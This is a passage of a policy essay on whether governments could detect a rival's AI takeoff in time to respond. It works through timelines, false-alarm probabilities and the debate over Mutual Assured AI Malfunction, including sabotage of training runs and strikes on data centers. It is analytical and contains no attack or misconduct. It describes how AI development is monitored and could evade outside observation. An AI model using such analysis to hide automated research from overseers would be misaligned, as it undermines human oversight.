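| Collection | 1 week | 6 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Analysis | 1 week | 4 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Agreement among officials | 1 week | 4 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Decision | 1 week | 3 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Total | 4 weeks | 17 weeks | 52 weeks |

Suppose, generously, that the sign appears on the first day of the takeoff. This is how much of the takeoff would remain when the government decided on its response:

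| Length of the takeoff | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | None | None | None |
| 6 months | 22 weeks | 9 weeks | None |
| 2 years | 100 weeks | 87 weeks | 52 weeks |

A three-week takeoff would be too fast for any ordinary process, while a two-year takeoff would leave time even for a slow government. In a six-month takeoff, the closest of the three to the nine months in *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on how well the government works.

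Nine weeks may also be less useful than it sounds. A rival running at ten times the ordinary pace would already have made about 39 months' worth of progress by then, and at three times the ordinary pace about a year's worth. A cyberattack in response might take effect in days, but a government that wanted to catch up by building data centers could need two years.

Preparation can shorten some of the steps. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend that governments write and rehearse response plans in advance. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) wants American officials to rehearse the decision to halt a Chinese AGI project, including when to step in and by what means. AI itself might speed up collection and analysis. SCSP (2025), a Washington think tank, expected future systems to track signs of conflict more accurately by using more data, although it had found no system that could reliably predict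 crises. (That was in April 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.)

Governments can act quickly when the facts are public and they have the legal power to intervene. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after the company released it. But officials could try Fable 5 themselves, and Anthropic was subject to American law, neither of which would be true of an unreleased model in another country.

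### What one alarm is worth

A government could save time by acting on the first sign, but it would then often act on false alarms. Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a rival is in takeoff. They watch an indicator, such as a sharp cut in what customers are allowed to use, that appears in 70% of real takeoffs and in 20% of other cases. The chance of a takeoff, once the indicator has appeared, is

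(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.16

In 1,000 such hypothetical situations, the rival is in takeoff in 50. The alarm goes off in 35 of those and in 190 of the other 950. Only 35 of the 225 alarms are correct, because takeoffs are rare.

A second indicator with the same error rates helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. This might be roughly true of cuts in usage and a sudden halt to publishing, but not of cuts in usage and higher prices, because a surge in demand can cause both. Suppose such surges cause so many of the false alarms that, when the first indicator gives one, the second has a 60% chance of giving one too. The second indicator's overall false-alarm rate could still be 20%.

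| Indicators that appear | Real takeoffs per 1,000 situations | False alarms | Chance of a takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35 | 190 | 16% |
| Two, independent | 25 | 38 | 39% |
| Two, often with the same cause | 25 | 114 | 18% |
| Three, independent | 17 | 8 | 69% |

The second indicator raises the chance from 16% to 39% if it is independent of the first, but only to 18% if the same surge in demand usually sets off both. Analysts who counted indicators without asking what caused them could therefore be much too confident. Likewise, two spy reports that come from the same employee are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

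Waiting for more indicators also raises the risk of missing a real takeoff. In the example, both independent indicators appear in only 49% of real takeoffs, and all three in 34%. A government that insisted on all three would miss about two-thirds of real takeoffs.

False alarms also add up. Suppose an indicator has a 20% chance of giving a false alarm each month, independently of other months. Analysts who check it monthly have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the rival does nothing unusual. If they react only when two such indicators, independent of each other, appear in the same month, the chance is still 39%. After a few false alarms, officials might stop listening to the warnings.

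Officials who see the same evidence may also reasonably disagree because they started with different estimates. Two independent alarms bring someone who started at 1% to 11%, and someone who started at 20% to 75%. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to start very low and dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have no experience of it. Much stronger evidence failed to persuade President Truman, who said in January 1953, days after leaving office, that he wasn't convinced the Soviet Union had a working atomic bomb, although it had tested three.

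How sure a leader needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let F be the harm from attacking a rival that wasn't in takeoff, and L the harm from failing to stop one that was. If an attack would work, it does more good than harm on average when the chance of a takeoff is above

F / (F + L)

If attacking over a false alarm is as bad as missing a real takeoff, a leader would attack only when a takeoff is at least 50% likely, and two independent alarms aren't enough to reach that threshold. But a leader who thinks missing a takeoff would be nine times as bad has a threshold of 10%, and would attack after a single alarm even though 84% of such alarms are false.

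### Deterrence that depends on observation

The best-known proposal for how states should respond to a rival's takeoff is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would stand by while a rival used AI to gain dominance, and that rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded. Their options would range from covert interference with training to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centers. A state that expected this wouldn't try, or so the argument goes. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.)

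In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the clearest trigger for sabotage under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. This could happen on a developer's existing chips, so MAIM depends on whether outsiders can detect a software-only takeoff.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on monitoring compute, chips and data centers, when new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data could be just as important. The United States might see China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a powerful new architecture and not respond at all.

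Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts that are too fast for spies and inspectors to follow. Agencies would have to watch many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some of these work at several sites. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the methods behind it. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its AI look weaker.

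The number of laboratories seems the least serious of these problems. A takeoff needs a lot of compute, so only a few developers could have one soon, and they are well known. Arnold's point about algorithms is much stronger, because the same chips and buildings can serve customers one month and run automated researchers the next.

### Red lines that outsiders can't monitor

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He argues that deterrence needs a red line, an act that will bring a response. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and the other side must be able to tell when the rival has crossed it.

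Fully automated research is a poor red line by this standard. Abecassis points out that it is very close to things everyone accepts, such as AI systems that write software by themselves. A developer can also approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI does largely by itself rose from 1% to 26% in five months, but no single week's increase would have seemed large enough to act on.

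A more specific red line would be easier to check but might not correspond to the danger. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on red lines, and one warned that the more concrete a line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, a rule against AI writing 80% of a company's code would be fairly clear, but Anthropic passed that level by June, and METR still found in October that the company was progressing only about twice as fast as before.

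MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, which would solve the monitoring problem. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat is credible only if a state can already see when its rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, and it can't see that without inspections.

He would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute. Outsiders can observe both, but a line there would delay many of AI's benefits. It would also soon need revising. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions that better hardware and algorithms would probably make any such regime temporary.

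A fixed line may be the wrong thing to look for anyway. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that superintelligence has no exact starting point and that the size of the gap between rivals matters instead. China would have little to fear from an American system if its own were nearly as good. An official would then need to know how far ahead the rival was, and a hidden lead would conceal that.

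### Acting on poor intelligence

Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, think that intelligence on a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their warning that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The threshold calculation supports this warning, because the more a leader fears missing a takeoff, the weaker the evidence needed for an attack to make sense.

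In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs about AI progress matter more for peace than the progress itself. A state might attack a rival that was nowhere near a takeoff, or ignore one that was close. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees a long period of uncertainty as the main danger and suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because speed encourages developers to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but a software-only takeoff could be fast and secret.

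A warning could be dangerous even if leaders believe it, because it could provoke a preventive war. Rendall and colleagues think that clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would make such a war more likely, and that leaders who regard superintelligence as fantasy are less likely to start one.

### How far the reply succeeds

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the critics on several points. (AI Frontiers published both this essay and Arnold's. Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief.)

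They say that most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes a takeoff of days or weeks, but it is less convincing for a takeoff of six months. In the middle case above, the government has nine weeks left even if it gets a reliable sign on the first day. If the sign came three months late, the takeoff would be over before the government had decided anything.

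They are also right that frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide easily, at least for now. A state would therefore know what to attack, but it couldn't learn when to attack by watching a data center, which looks much the same during a takeoff as before it. So this answers the objection that sabotage would lack targets, but not Arnold's objection about algorithms.

Hendrycks and Khoja then argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, but rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. This is a good reply to the complaint that MAIM's red lines are vague. But deterrence has a much bigger problem than vagueness if a government doesn't know that its rival has acted. A government would know if its power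 grid had failed, but it might not know if a rival had automated its research.

The strongest part of the reply is that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, because two frightened states could misread each other even without MAIM. MAIM might also make false alarms less dangerous, because it recommends that states start with small measures and communicate before they escalate. A 16% chance of a takeoff may well justify more spying or a demand for inspections, but it would hardly justify a missile strike.

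But a government may not learn much from those small measures. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardened its project and refused demands for transparency would amply confirm its belligerent intentions. A state that only wanted to protect its companies' secrets would probably refuse too. If 90% of states in takeoff refused inspections, and 70% of other states did too, a refusal would raise the estimated chance of a takeoff only from 16% to 19%.

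They are probably right that spies could learn a lot, but Arnold notes that spying works better for China than for the United States. Under MAIM, the side with the better spies could make informed threats while the other side would have to guess. The reply therefore shows that MAIM didn't create the detection problem and that there might be time to act on good intelligence, but not where that intelligence would come from.

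### Responses that need less warning

Mazarr thinks people on all sides of the debate assume too sudden a change. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no single moment when one state could gain complete dominance. A slower and more uneven transition would give more warning time, but it would also make each step easier to dismiss.

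His proposed strategy depends less on acting at the right moment. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather more intelligence, and try not to fall far behind. Above all, they would make their societies and AI industries more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to discourage attacks by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt. A government can build this resilience before it has any evidence of a takeoff, so a false alarm would do little harm.

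However, resilience makes the other side's intelligence problem worse. Mazarr's suggestions include hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, which would protect them from attack but also make it harder for a rival to count chips or notice a change in how they are used. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see some forms of hardening as a drastic escalation. Measures meant to protect a state from an alarmed rival could therefore alarm that rival, even if the state had nothing to hide.
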